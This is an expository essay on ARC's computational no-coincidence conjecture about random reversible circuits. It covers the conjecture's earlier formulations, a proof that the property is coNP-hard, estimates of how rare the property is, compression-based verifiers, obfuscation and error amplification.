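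Gates on two wires would be too simple, because circuits made of them can compute only affine permutations, as *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) points out. In an affine permutation, each output bit depends only on whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. Finding an exception to P then amounts to solving a system of linear equations, which V could do quickly without advice.

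Some of the gates also need to change an all-zeros input. A circuit of Toffoli gates never changes the all-zeros string, so that string is an exception to P. If the conjecture covered only such circuits, none of them would have P, and V could meet both conditions by rejecting every circuit. Seven in eight of the 40,320 gates change the input 000, so ARC's random circuits do not have this problem.

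The circuits must also be deep enough to mix their inputs thoroughly. He and O'Donnell (2024), in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits*, proved that random circuits whose gates act on neighbouring wires need a depth of only roughly n to give any fixed number of inputs outputs that are almost indistinguishable from random distinct strings. If an older conjecture in cryptography is right, no efficient algorithm that can only run these circuits on inputs of its choice could tell them from random shuffles. ARC's circuits have n² layers, far more than this. ARC thinks the exact distribution of circuits probably doesn't matter much as long as the mixing is good. Versions of the conjecture for neural networks need a different baseline, and Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose one in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*.

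### A circuit that might have the property

Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible structure. If an input ends in n zeros, the last n bits of the output depend only on the middle n bits of the input. Those middle bits have 2^n possible values, each with a 2^−n chance of producing an exception. The probability that there are no exceptions is therefore (1 − 2^−n)^(2^n), which is about 1/e, or 37%.

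V must accept every such circuit that has P. The only apparent reason for any of them to have P is that they leave the first n bits unchanged, but the 63% that lack P do this too. ARC concludes that V should accept a circuit for this reason, so it will inevitably accept many circuits that lack P.

This does not violate the condition on random circuits, because a random circuit is extremely unlikely to be of this kind. Only 24 of the 40,320 possible gates, or 1 in 1,680, leave a given wire unchanged and ignore its value when acting on the other two. For n = 10, the chance that a given wire meets such a gate in all 100 layers is less than 1 in 10^322, and the circuit would need ten such wires.

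### Formulations that ARC abandoned

ARC first tried the idea on graphs. Hilton describes a version about triangles in a random graph with three groups of n vertices. Edges run only between different groups, and each possible edge is present with a probability of about 1/√n. With 10,000 vertices in each group, that probability is 1%, and the expected number of triangles is about a million, give or take a few thousand. A graph with far more than ten million triangles would be an outrageous coincidence.

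The corresponding principle turned out to be true, even for a verifier that runs in linear time. A polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles directly. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents. ARC decided these settings were not rich enough to be interesting and turned to circuits.

The first version of the conjecture for circuits used ordinary Boolean circuits with n inputs and one output, and the surprising property was that the circuit always outputs 1. V had to meet the same two conditions as in the current version. ARC found two problems with this first version.

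Random circuits do not behave like random functions. In a deep circuit made of layers of AND gates, if half the bits in a wide layer are 1, about a quarter of those in the next layer will be, then a sixteenth, and after ten layers a fraction of about 2^−1024. Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020) showed in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* that very deep random circuits of only AND gates, or only OR gates, all compute the same function. Circuits of balanced gates, such as majority votes, can produce every Boolean function with equal probability. According to ARC, some of the most natural distributions of random circuits consist mostly of circuits whose output is constant. Under such distributions, it is no coincidence when a circuit always outputs 1. If more than 1% of random circuits do so, the two conditions contradict each other, because V would have to accept all of those circuits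 and reject 99% of random ones.

The other problem remains even if random circuits do behave like random functions. V can run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if the output is always 1. Seven fixed inputs are enough, since a random function outputs 1 on all seven with probability 1/128, which is below 1%. This V meets both conditions without any advice, so the statement is true whether or not there is a reason for the circuit's outputs.

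ARC then tried circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs, and the property that the circuit never outputs all zeros. A random function would output all zeros on about 2^n of its 2^(2n) inputs, but a verifier that tried inputs at random would need about 2^n attempts to find one. This fixed the sampling problem but not the other. If a random circuit's output is constant, it is unlikely to be all zeros, so most random circuits would have the property.

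The current version keeps this property and changes the circuits. The last n input bits of a reversible circuit are fixed to 0, which leaves 2n free, and only the last n output bits are considered. P holds if those output bits are never all 0. Since every layer of a reversible circuit is a bijection, the circuit as a whole cannot become a constant function, however deep it is. ARC says it is not attached to this formulation and would revise it if someone found a clever sampling-based verifier that made it trivial.

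### Why the property is hard to check

Deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every question in coNP. The proof begins with an ordinary circuit D that has n input bits and one output. D is satisfiable if some input makes it output 1, and deciding whether a circuit is unsatisfiable is one of the hardest questions in coNP. From D, ARC constructs a reversible function C′ on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z:

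- If D(x) = 1, C′ leaves all three blocks unchanged.
- If D(x) = 0, C′ flips every bit of z and leaves x and y unchanged.

C′ is reversible because applying it twice restores the input. When an input ends in n zeros, z is all zeros. If D(x) = 1, the output for such an input also ends in n zeros, so the input is an exception to P. If D(x) = 0, the output ends in n ones. So C′ has P exactly when D is unsatisfiable.

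ARC gives this construction in a footnote but mistakenly concludes that C′ has P if and only if D is satisfiable. That would make P NP-hard. But P is in coNP, because a single exception is a short certificate that a circuit lacks it, so this would imply that NP = coNP, settling a famous open problem. Replacing "satisfiable" with "unsatisfiable" corrects the argument, which then proves what ARC intended. The forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* adds that P is coNP-complete, since it is also in coNP.

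The construction doesn't show how to build C′ from small reversible gates, given that D's AND and OR gates are not reversible. The usual remedy is to add spare wires that start at 0 and hold intermediate results. With these wires, any Boolean circuit can be converted into a reversible one whose size is proportional to the original number of gates, a standard result that *Two combinatorial MA-complete problems* (2020) describes as folklore.

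The wires of y cannot serve as spare wires, because an input that ends in n zeros can have any value of y. But the final zeros themselves can. Suppose that D has s gates. Give C′ 3N wires instead of 3n, where N is at least n and at least s + 1, and put x on some of the first 2N wires. On every input that matters for P, the last N wires start at 0. The circuit then works as follows:

1. For each gate of D in turn, a reversible gate writes the result on a fresh spare wire. For an AND gate, this is a Toffoli gate with the spare wire as its third bit. After s gates, one spare wire holds D(x).
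2. One more gate flips another of the last N wires if D(x) = 0.
3. The gates from step 1 run again in reverse order, which returns all the spare wires to 0.

The output ends in N zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. Without the third step, intermediate results would usually leave some 1s among the last N bits, so C′ could have P even though D was satisfiable. The whole circuit has only 2s + 1 gates, so a computer can construct it quickly. Jordan's problem needed a more elaborate proof because equivalent circuits must agree on every input, so the proof could not assume that any spare wire starts at 0.

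### From 99% to 100%

If the conjecture's 99% were 100%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The 100% version has to exclude circuits that have P, since V must accept those. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* therefore applies the condition on random circuits only to those that lack P. Hilton considers this version equivalent to ARC's wording if only a tiny fraction of random circuits have P, which he thinks is very likely. Otherwise, he says, P would not be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture.

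Suppose V never accepted a circuit without P, whatever the advice. Then any π that led V to accept would be a short certificate that the circuit has P, so P would be in NP. Every problem in coNP reduces to deciding whether a circuit has P, so all of coNP would be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then P has short certificates, and a V that checks them never makes a mistake.

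V has to be right only about circuits that ARC's distribution can produce, but this would not help, because C′ is one of them. It has 2s + 1 gates, which is at most N², so it fits into N² layers with one working gate in each and gates that do nothing everywhere else. The chance of drawing it is therefore tiny but positive.

Hilton uses random strings to explain why the missing 1% matters. In a long random string of bits, the share of 0s is almost certainly between 49.9% and 50.1%, but a random string could consist entirely of 0s. Similarly, almost all random circuits look random, and V only has to detect when a circuit looks non-random in a way that could give it P. For example, V could flag a circuit as possibly structured if its proportions of gate types differ too much from those of a random circuit. This would catch the circuit of NOT gates. A V that never made mistakes would also have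 to establish whether the structure really produces P.

V therefore tests for plausibility rather than proof. ARC regards π as a heuristic argument, written in a formal language that V can process. Because V may wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits, its acceptance is weak evidence about a circuit designed to fool it. Anyone can build a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and has an exception hidden among the rest.

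It is unclear how close to 100% the figure could get. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* gives a method for reducing V's errors. Whether V wrongly accepts a circuit C is a question in NP, because the advice and an exception to P together certify the error. Lacking P is NP-complete, so there is a quick translation f such that f(C) lacks P exactly when V wrongly accepts C. A stricter verifier then requires advice for both C and f(C). If C has P, then f(C) also has P and V accepts both. If V wrongly accepts C, then f(C) lacks P and V may reject f(C).

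The method works if V rejects at least some fixed fraction of these translated circuits, which the post has to assume. If the fraction were half, ten rounds would reduce the error rate from 1% to about 0.001%. But the translated circuits are not random, and they might have a structure that V always accepts. Hilton did not see why the assumption should be true, but he found the resulting conjecture plausible. In that conjecture, the error rate can be as small as one likes, but the computation V needs may grow exponentially as the rate shrinks.

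A much slower growth in V's running time would be harder to believe. In the comments on the post, an ARC researcher pointed out that there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size. If the running time grew only in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the error rate, V could make ε smaller than the probability of any single circuit and still run in polynomial time. V would then make no errors, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The researcher thought it unlikely that anyone could easily show this equivalence.

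## Why a circuit should not have the property by chance

The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has it for a reason. This is believable only if a circuit would almost never have P by chance, so ARC needs to estimate how often that would happen.

### The estimate and its assumption

In a random shuffle, each of the 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros is an exception to P with probability 2^−n. Treating these inputs as independent, the probability that none of them is an exception is

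(1 − 2^−n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

The approximation works because (1 − 2^−n)^(2^n) is close to 1/e, and the full expression raises this to the power 2^n. For n = 10, the approximation gives e^−1024, or about 10^−445.

The inputs are not quite independent, because a shuffle never sends two of them to the same output. For large n, this makes the exact probability smaller by a factor of about e, which hardly matters for a probability this small. For n = 1 the exact probability is 1 in 70, since the four inputs ending in 0 must fill exactly the four outputs ending in 1. ARC's random circuits with n = 1 are single random gates, so 1.4% of them have P. V would have to accept all of these, so it could not reject 99% of circuits. The conjecture, read literally, is therefore false for n = 1 and makes sense only for larger n.

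The key assumption, that a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle, cannot be exactly true. He and O'Donnell point out that almost all of the shuffles that small gates can produce need about as many gates as there are strings to shuffle, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 10 that is about a billion gates, while the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) circuits have 1,000. ARC accordingly says the real probability of P is much higher than e^(−2^n).

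One kind of structure gives a sense of how much higher the true probability is. A bit can pass through the whole circuit with gates at most flipping it or moving it to another wire. A random gate passes on a given input bit like this with probability 3/35, so the bit survives n² layers with probability (3/35)^(n²). If it starts and ends among the last n wires and is flipped an odd number of times, the circuit has P, because a 0 that goes in always comes out as a 1. For n = 10 this happens with probability about 10^−106, which is more than 10^300 times the estimate. So e^(−2^n) describes how often a circuit would have P with no structure to cause it, which is how ARC uses the number.

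### What mathematicians have proved

Proofs cannot show that P is as rare as e^(−2^n) for real circuits, because surviving bits alone make it more common than that, but they can still show that P is rare. Gay and colleagues call a random circuit ε-approximately k-wise independent if its outputs on any k different inputs are jointly distributed like k random different strings, up to an error of ε in the probability of any event. They study brickwork circuits, in which gates act on neighbouring wires in a fixed staggered pattern. On w wires, a depth of about w·k², apart from logarithmic factors, is enough to reduce ε to 2^(−wk).

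The case k = 2 is enough for a bound on P. Let X be the number of exceptions. For a random shuffle, X has an average of 2^n and a variance slightly below 2^n. P means that X = 0, which is 2^n below the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of landing that far from the average is at most the variance divided by the square of the distance:

2^n / 2^(2n) = 2^−n.

The variance of X depends only on pairs of inputs, so the argument also applies to random circuits whose outputs are nearly independent in pairs. An error of ε in that independence adds at most ε·2^(2n) to the bound. With w = 3n and k = 2, ε is 2^(−6n), so the error adds at most 2^(−4n). Fewer than 1% of random circuits have P when n is at least 7, and at most about one in a thousand do when n = 10. Near-independence among larger groups of k outputs gives stronger bounds, roughly 2^(−nk/2), but needs deeper circuits.

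ARC's circuits connect their gates to wires at random instead of to neighbours, but pairs of outputs become independent quickly there too. After one layer, the output for any single input is uniformly random. The difference between two inputs takes longer to spread. If they differ on one wire, there is a 3/7 chance that they still differ on only one wire after the next layer. For n = 10, the chance that they differ on only one wire after every one of the 100 layers is about 10^−37.

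Dunbar and Aaronson rely on the work of Gay and colleagues when they call P rare. Hilton instead described its rarity as a very weak consequence of the conjecture that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell them from random shuffles by running them. The rarity of P doesn't quite follow from that conjecture on the usual definition of "efficient". Shuffles drawn only from those with P would also count as pseudorandom, because an algorithm would need about 2^n attempts to notice that the exceptions were missing. The theorem about pairs closes this gap without any unproved assumption.

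### Counting the circuits

A property can be very unlikely for any one circuit and still hold for some circuits by chance, if there are enough of them. Hilton uses this to judge whether a coincidence is outrageous. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility, and each possibility has a 1% chance of having the property, then about ten of the 1,024 possibilities will have it by chance, and no further explanation is needed. A coincidence needs an explanation only if its probability is far below one divided by the number of candidates.

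In each layer of ARC's circuits, there are (3n)!/(6^n · n!) ways to divide the wires among the gates and 40,320^n ways to choose the gates. The number of circuits is the product of these two numbers, raised to the power n².

| n | Gates | Number of circuits | Chance of P without structure | Expected number with P by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10^6,414 | 10^−445 | 10^5,969 |
| 15 | 3,375 | 10^22,809 | 10^−14,231 | 10^8,578 |
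| 16 | 4,096 | 10^27,907 | 10^−28,462 | 10^−555 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 10^56,033 | 10^−455,391 | 10^−399,358 |

So there should be circuits that have P by chance up to n = 15, and none from n = 16. Many circuits compute the same shuffle, because a NOT or a swap of two wires can move from the end of one gate to the start of the next. Counting each such family once doesn't move the boundary, since it leaves about 10^17,160 circuits for n = 15, still more than enough to expect some with P.

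Circuits up to n = 15 that have the property by chance are consistent with the conjecture. Each has at most 2^30 inputs that end in n zeros, about a billion, and V can try them all with a constant amount of work.

V also has to handle circuits with more gates than ARC's n³, and allowing more gates makes more circuits possible. For n = 8, about 14 gates, placed anywhere on the 24 wires, are enough to give e^256 circuits, the number needed to expect one that has the property by chance. This takes about 50,000 gates for n = 20 and about 5 × 10^13 for n = 50. The required number of gates is always close to 2^n divided by a slowly growing factor, which is about 24 for n = 50. V can try all 2^(2n) inputs on a circuit that large in time polynomial in its size, roughly the cube of the size times a small factor. Chance alone therefore cannot refute the conjecture, because V can use brute force at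 the sizes where circuits have the property by chance, and there should be no such circuits at sizes where brute force is too slow.

A circuit can have P partly because of its structure and partly by chance. Circuits that leave their first n wires unchanged have P with a probability of 37%. If only j of those wires are idle, and the rest of the circuit has no structure, the probability falls to e^(−2^(n−j)). For n = 100 and j = 77, this is about e^(−8,400,000), but ARC's distribution contains more than e^(10,000,000) such circuits, so some of them should have P. V has to accept those circuits, and the idle wires are the only reason it can use, even though they leave P extremely unlikely. Accepting this reason is safe because random circuits practically never have 77 idle wires, but the example shows how weak a "reason" V must sometimes accept.

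### What the small circuits show

ARC's only experimental evidence about circuits with P comes from small random circuits in which the reason for P was obvious. Neyman mentioned them, without giving their sizes, to a LessWrong commenter who asked why anyone should expect a short argument for a circuit chosen at random from all depth-n circuits with P.

The calculation with surviving bits suggests why the reason was so easy to see. For n = 4 and a depth of four layers, about one circuit in 28,000 has P because of a surviving bit. If circuits were random shuffles, about one in 26 million would have P by luck. Surviving bits would therefore account for about 900 times as many circuits with P as luck would, and this ratio grows quickly with n at the same proportions.

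This mildly supports ARC's view that circuits have P because of structure rather than luck. But it provides very little evidence about the conjecture, which covers every circuit with P, not just typical ones. Random sampling finds the most common structures first, and these are the simplest. A circuit that has P for a complicated reason would hardly ever turn up, however many such circuits exist at larger sizes. Neyman wrote that the experiments leave the question open for large circuits and that ARC's belief rests mostly on the intuition behind Gowers's principle.

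### Objections from irreducibility and compression

Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Some objections to it are really objections to the no-coincidence principle in general.

Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that, for many simple systems, the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. A LessWrong commenter argued from this that most mathematical truths are arbitrary and have no explanation shorter than checking them. An example would be the fact that a particular randomly chosen program, still running after 15,000 steps, never stops. On this view, π and the primes are misleading examples, because mathematicians choose to study objects that turn out to have explanations. No general method could separate these objects from the arbitrary ones, since no algorithm can decide which programs stop.

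Hilton answered with the test of counting candidates. Arbitrary facts are mostly unsurprising, because there are so many programs that some will do any given thing. The table shows that P passes the test from n = 16, which addresses the possibility that a circuit has P by luck, but not that it has P as the result of a long computation that nobody can summarise.

The circuits that ARC uses to show that P is hard to check look like such cases. Each is built from an ordinary circuit D and has P exactly when D is unsatisfiable, which may be true for no short reason. V can accept all of these circuits without checking whether D is satisfiable, because their last gates undo their first, which practically never happens in a random circuit. Many of the circuits it accepts will not have P. The objection therefore requires a circuit whose computation is irreducible and which also looks random in every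 way that V can detect.

The same commenter also cited Gödel's speed-up theorem, which says that any sufficiently strong formal system has theorems whose proofs in that system are enormously longer than in a stronger one. He argued that any formal language for heuristic arguments would have the same weakness, so some truths would look like coincidences. Hilton had already replied to an earlier version of this argument, saying that V does not check proofs.

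That reply is stronger than it may seem. Gödel's method, applied to V, would try to build a circuit that has P exactly when V rejects it. Since V must accept every circuit that has P, it would have to accept this one, which would then lack P. A proof system must never make such a mistake, but the conjecture allows V to make it as long as few random circuits resemble this one. It is also doubtful that the circuit could exist, because it would have to simulate V reading a description of the circuit itself, which would normally take more gates than the circuit has.

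A more moderate doubt is that the principle holds for compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but fails in general. The first part is easy to confirm for circuits. Let V accept a circuit when given a program that prints it quickly and is at least ten bits shorter than the circuit's plain description. Because there are so few short programs, fewer than one random circuit in 500 qualifies. This V accepts every circuit with a surviving bit, since a program that follows the bit can save about 3.5 bits of description per layer. It also accepts the circuits built from D, because a program can generate their last gates from their first ones.

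The open question is then about circuits with P that have no shorter description from which a fast program can recover them. If the program may be slow, every circuit with P has a shorter description, namely its position in a list of all such circuits. At most about one circuit in 2^n has P, so the position takes roughly n fewer bits to write than the circuit. But recovering the circuit from its position means working through the list, which takes exponential time.

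Neyman's argument for the conjecture is that P would be too unlikely to occur without special structure, so a circuit with P probably has some. The counting supports this, but only if structure means a shorter description, which may take exponentially long to unpack. V must be able to check the structure quickly. This structure can be more than a short program, since V can also follow a long list of gate replacements back to a simple circuit. The rarity of P makes the conjecture reasonable, but the estimate e^(−2^n) does not imply its hardest part, that every circuit with P has structure a fast algorithm can confirm.

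### An obvious conjecture that failed

How far to trust intuition here depends partly on its record. The bunkbed conjecture, which Kasteleyn proposed in 1985, seemed obvious for decades. Take a network of points joined by edges, put a copy above it, and connect some points to their copies with vertical posts. Then delete each edge in either network with probability 1/2, keeping all the posts. The conjecture was that, for any two points u and v in the lower network, u is at least as likely to remain connected to v as to the copy of v.

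Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025), in *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, gave a counterexample whose floor plan has 7,222 points, 14,442 edges and three posts. The upstairs connection is more likely, but by less than 10^−4,331. Before finding it, they had tested a stronger version of the conjecture on every connected network with up to eight points and found no violation. They had also used a neural network to search for counterexamples with 20 and 30 points, estimating the probabilities from up to 4,000 random samples at a time, and all the results favoured the conjecture.

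The counterexample came from theory. The mathematician Hollom had found a violation in a related setting where each connection joins three points. With ten points and six such connections, the probability is 13/64 upstairs and 12/64 on the same floor. Gladkov and colleagues replaced each three-way connection with a piece of ordinary network of 1,205 points that imitates it closely enough to preserve the violation. A computer calculation suggests that a version with 82 points also works, but there the two probabilities differ by only about 10^−47, so sampling would never have detected the violation.

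The bunkbed counterexample is consistent with the no-coincidence principle, because the violation has a complete explanation. But it is evidence against an expectation used to argue for the computational no-coincidence conjecture, that a reason, if there is one, will become apparent early. Gowers expects this of any bias in the digits of π. In the bunkbed problem, the reason lay in a deliberate construction that small examples and random searches would not come close to reaching, and its effect was too small to measure. A circuit that has P without any quickly checkable reason could be just as hard to find, and ARC's small circuits would look the same whether or not such a circuit exists.

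## What would count as a proof or a refutation

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is about the existence of a verifier, so a single circuit cannot refute it the way a single network refuted the bunkbed conjecture. If one verifier fails on some circuit, another may succeed.

### The logical form

According to the conjecture, some V meets both conditions at every size beyond the smallest. A proof would normally describe a particular V and show that it does this, while a refutation has to show that every V fails. If a particular V fails, a computer with unlimited time would eventually find the failure, because there are only finitely many circuits of each size and finitely many advice strings to try with each. The claim that a particular V works is therefore like Goldbach's conjecture, in that one failure disproves it and no amount of checking proves it. But there are infinitely many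 candidates for V, so finding a failure in each of the first million would bring a computer no closer to refuting the conjecture.

At realistic sizes, it can be hard to show that V fails even when it does. One can show that V accepts too many random circuits by drawing a thousand of them and finding advice that works for a few hundred. To show that V wrongly rejects a circuit, one must be certain that the circuit has P and that no advice string works. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, which proposes a way to disguise reversible circuits. They warn that one of their assumptions may be impossible to falsify efficiently even if it is false, because nobody has a feasible way to be sure even that a given circuit computes the identity.

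Let Q be the property that V rejects a circuit with every advice string. One accepted string shows that a circuit lacks Q, so Q is in coNP. The conjecture is equivalent to the existence of a coNP property that at least 99% of random reversible circuits have and that no circuit satisfying P has.

Properties that most random circuits have are easy to find. For example, in most random circuits, no input bit reaches the output unchanged except for being flipped or moved. But this excludes only one cause of P, so a circuit with this property could still satisfy P. Q has to exclude every possible cause.

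### Uninteresting ways to be true

If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so a refutation that used no unproved assumptions would prove that NP and coNP are different. It would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that fast algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. If they could, reversing their answers would solve every problem in coNP, and the two classes would be the same. Most theorists believe that NP and coNP are different, so this is hardly evidence for the conjecture, but it does make an unconditional refutation very unlikely in the near future.

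The conjecture would also be true if a fast algorithm could find an exception in 99% of random circuits. V could run the algorithm and reject only if it found an exception. V would then need no advice and would never reject a circuit with P. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks its formal statement is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

Some variants of the conjecture are true for reasons like this. Suppose V receives logical formulas with three variables in each clause instead of circuits, and the surprising property is that no assignment satisfies the formula. If a formula has as many random clauses as variables, it is almost always satisfiable, and a simple procedure usually finds a solution. The procedure looks for a variable that appears only with a NOT or only without one, sets it so that its clauses are true, deletes those clauses,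 and repeats. A V that rejects exactly when this procedure succeeds meets both conditions.

Variants of the conjecture are also trivial if the surprising property has its own certificates. For example, a random graph almost never contains a very large clique, a set of points that are all joined to each other. But if a graph does contain one, the advice can list its points. P is harder to certify because it is a claim about every input.

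A more ambitious variant, which is probably false, would allow any distribution that a fast algorithm can sample and let V depend on the distribution. Let G be a pseudorandom generator, a fast algorithm that stretches a random n-bit seed into 2n bits that no fast algorithm can tell from random bits. For any 2n-bit string y, there is a formula that is satisfiable exactly when G outputs y on some seed. Suppose y is G's output on a random seed, except that with probability 2^-n it is a random 2n-bit string instead. The resulting formula is almost always satisfiable.

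V would have to accept the formula for every y that G cannot output, which is almost every string, and reject 99% of the formulas for strings that G does output. Given advice, V would therefore be able to confirm that a string did not come from G. Cryptographers have conjectured that no such test exists for some generators. ARC's conjecture needs a test in the opposite direction, where V accepts the circuits with structure and rejects the random ones. This is easier because advice can point to structure.

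### Why there may be no proof

ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, meaning that the axioms can neither prove nor refute it. ARC thinks this because it expects nobody to be able to rule out that some circuit has P purely by chance, however implausible that is.

If some V does meet both conditions, proving it would require showing that every circuit in which V finds no structure has an exception. At n = 16, the expected number of ARC's circuits that have P by luck was about 10^−555, and it falls extremely fast as n grows, so there is almost certainly no such circuit. But this is a heuristic estimate, and a proof would have to derive the existence of an exception from the absence of structure alone, for infinitely many circuits at once. Dyson's claim about reversed powers of two presents the same problem. Hilton cites John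 Conway's word "probvious" for statements like these, which have a convincing heuristic argument but perhaps no proof.

Some claims about the absence of structure are unprovable even in individual cases. A string is Kolmogorov random if no program shorter than the string prints it. Monroe (2022) points out that a positive share of strings are Kolmogorov random but cannot be proved to be. Individual circuits are easier, because if a circuit has an exception, the exception itself proves that there is one. Only the general statement about all circuits might be unprovable.

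ARC's view about ZFC is unlikely to become a theorem either. To prove that ZFC cannot settle whether a particular V works, someone would have to show that ZFC cannot refute the claim that it works. If V failed, a finite computation would reveal the failure, and ZFC could verify the computation. So a proof of independence would also prove that V works. If ARC is right, such a proof would need axioms stronger than those of ZFC.

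ARC nevertheless thinks it is realistic to find a specific V that probably meets both conditions, even if nobody can ever prove that it does. As with Goldbach's conjecture, the evidence would be an estimate that no circuit should be a counterexample by chance, together with the failure of serious attempts to find one.

### Counterexamples that a verifier can absorb

Suppose someone finds a circuit that has property P but that V rejects with every advice string. Then V does not meet the conditions, but we can change it to accept that circuit too. The same change works for any finite list of circuits.

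The same fix works for an infinite family if a fast algorithm G generates the family. Suppose G turns every seed s into a circuit G(s) that has P. The new verifier also accepts a circuit C when the advice is a seed s with G(s) = C, which it can check by running G. This introduces no new mistakes, because every additional circuit it accepts has P.

A LessWrong commenter used this kind of repair to argue that nobody can prove a counterexample. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits with a proof that they all have P, and V could take that proof as advice. Neyman replied that the argument applies only to constructive proofs. Someone might show that for every V there is a circuit with P that V rejects, without producing the circuit.

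The commenter's argument also has a gap when the family is explicit, because V would have to check that a given circuit belongs to the family, and there may be no short certificate of membership. For example, the family could be all circuits with P. Every member then has P by definition, but this does not help V recognise them. A refutation therefore needs circuits that no fast algorithm can generate from seeds of reasonable length.

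Cryptography can hide a circuit's structure very well, but not from someone who has the seed. For example, let S₁ and S₂ be random circuits that shuffle the strings ending in n zeros among themselves. They can consist of Toffoli gates, as long as any gate that flips one of the last n wires is controlled by another of those wires. Build a circuit that runs S₁, flips the last wire, and then runs S₂. An input ending in n zeros still ends in n zeros after S₁, but not after the flip. S₂ cannot restore the zeros, because it sends only strings ending in n zeros to strings ending in n zeros, so the circuit has P.

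This structure is obvious as written, but an obfuscator could disguise it. An obfuscator is a program that rewrites a circuit to hide its design without changing what it computes. The one that Canetti and colleagues propose repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with random equivalent groups. In the first stage, called "inflationary", the new groups are slightly larger than the old ones, which adds redundancy to the circuit. In the second, called "kneading", the new groups are the same size as the old ones, and the replacements spread the redundancy so that it is hard to find and remove. Canetti and colleagues call their analysis far from rigorous.

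If the disguise works well enough, no fast algorithm could tell the circuit from a random one, so every verifier that ignores its advice would fail. A verifier V can still succeed if its advice lists S₁, S₂ and the obfuscator's random choices, because V can then repeat the construction and check that it produces the circuit.

### A verifier that checks only compression

V can accept many families of circuits at once with a compression test, which accepts a circuit C if the advice is a program that prints C within a fixed polynomial number of steps and is at least ten bits shorter than C's plain description.

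If the plain description has L bits, ARC's distribution contains 2^L equally likely circuits. Fewer than 2^(L−9) programs have at most L − 10 bits, and each prints at most one circuit, so the test accepts fewer than 1 in 512 random circuits.

The program has to print C itself, because almost every circuit would pass a test that let the program print any shorter circuit with the same function. Canetti and colleagues use a similar counting argument to conclude that the share of random circuits with no smaller equivalent quickly tends to zero as the circuits grow.

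The conjecture is therefore true if every circuit with P compresses in this way, except at sizes where V can try every input. This is the open part, and compression reaches further than one might expect. Suppose that one of ARC's circuits computes the same function as some very simple circuit N with P, such as a single NOT gate on the last wire, but that its gates look completely random. A program can print the whole circuit without storing the gates of the last layer:

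1. Store every earlier layer, the wiring of the last layer, and N.
2. Choose one of the eight patterns of three bits, and put it on the three input wires of every gate in the last layer.
3. Run the earlier layers backwards from there to find the input x that produces these values.
4. Compute N(x). Since the circuit has the same function as N, this is also the circuit's output on x, so it shows what each gate in the last layer does to the chosen pattern.
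5. Repeat for the other seven patterns, and print the circuit.

Each gate takes about 15.3 bits to specify, so the program saves about 15.3n bits. The instructions and the description of N have a fixed length apart from a few bits to specify n, so for large n the program is shorter than the plain description. The test accepts the circuit even if the shortest chain of gate replacements that connects it to N is too long to write down. The test compares the two circuits on only eight inputs, so it does not verify that they are equivalent.

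The compression test probably does not accept every circuit with P. A circuit made from S₁, a flip and S₂ could be an exception if S₁ and S₂ are long and the obfuscator uses more random bits than it takes to describe the result. The list of random choices is then longer than the circuit, and there is no obvious shorter program, so the test may well reject the circuit. But a V that also allows the list of random choices as a proof would accept such circuits, so this failure would again not refute the conjecture.

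It also seems hard to prove that the compression test fails. Translating a hard problem into the question of whether a circuit compresses doesn't work if the translation is fast and produces circuits longer than its input. Those circuits always compress, because the input and the translation algorithm together make a shorter program. Complexity theorists study a closely related question, the minimum time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity problem, which is to find the shortest program for a string when running time also counts. *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia* (Mazor and Pass, 2026) shows, under strong cryptographic assumptions, that certain approximate versions of this problem are not NP-hard, at least under translations that also convert certificates.

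The compression test also shows how little the conjecture requires of the advice, because the test never checks P. For example, it accepts a circuit whose gates all do nothing, since a very short program prints that circuit. Yet every input ending in n zeros is an exception to P for this circuit. If all circuits with P did compress, the conjecture would be true, but the advice would not explain why any circuit has P.

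A stricter error limit would not exclude this kind of verifier. Neyman suspects that the 99% could be replaced by all but an exponentially small share of random circuits. The compression test can meet that limit too, because if the program has to be at least n + 1 bits shorter than the circuit, the test accepts fewer than one random circuit in 2^n. One could exclude the test by requiring the advice to improve an estimate of how many exceptions the circuit has, but the conjecture would then depend on a heuristic estimator, which ARC avoided by using a verifier.

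### Amplifying the conjecture

In March 2025, the computer scientist Glauber De Bona published the method for reducing V's errors by also testing a translated circuit. It needs an assumption he calls Reduction-Regularity. Let L be any set of circuits without P that is in NP and contains at most 1% of the random circuits without P. The assumption is that there is a fast translation f such that f(C) lacks P exactly when C is in L, and that at least a fixed fraction δ of the translated circuits without P lie outside L. The same δ must work for every L.

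The proof takes L to be the set of circuits that V wrongly accepts. The translation f turns each of these into a circuit without P, and V wrongly accepts at most a fraction 1 − δ of the results. A new verifier that requires advice for both C and f(C) therefore has an error rate at most 1 − δ times that of V. It still accepts every circuit with P, so the circuits it wrongly accepts can serve as L in the next round. After m rounds, the error rate is at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)^m, which can be made as small as one likes by adding rounds.

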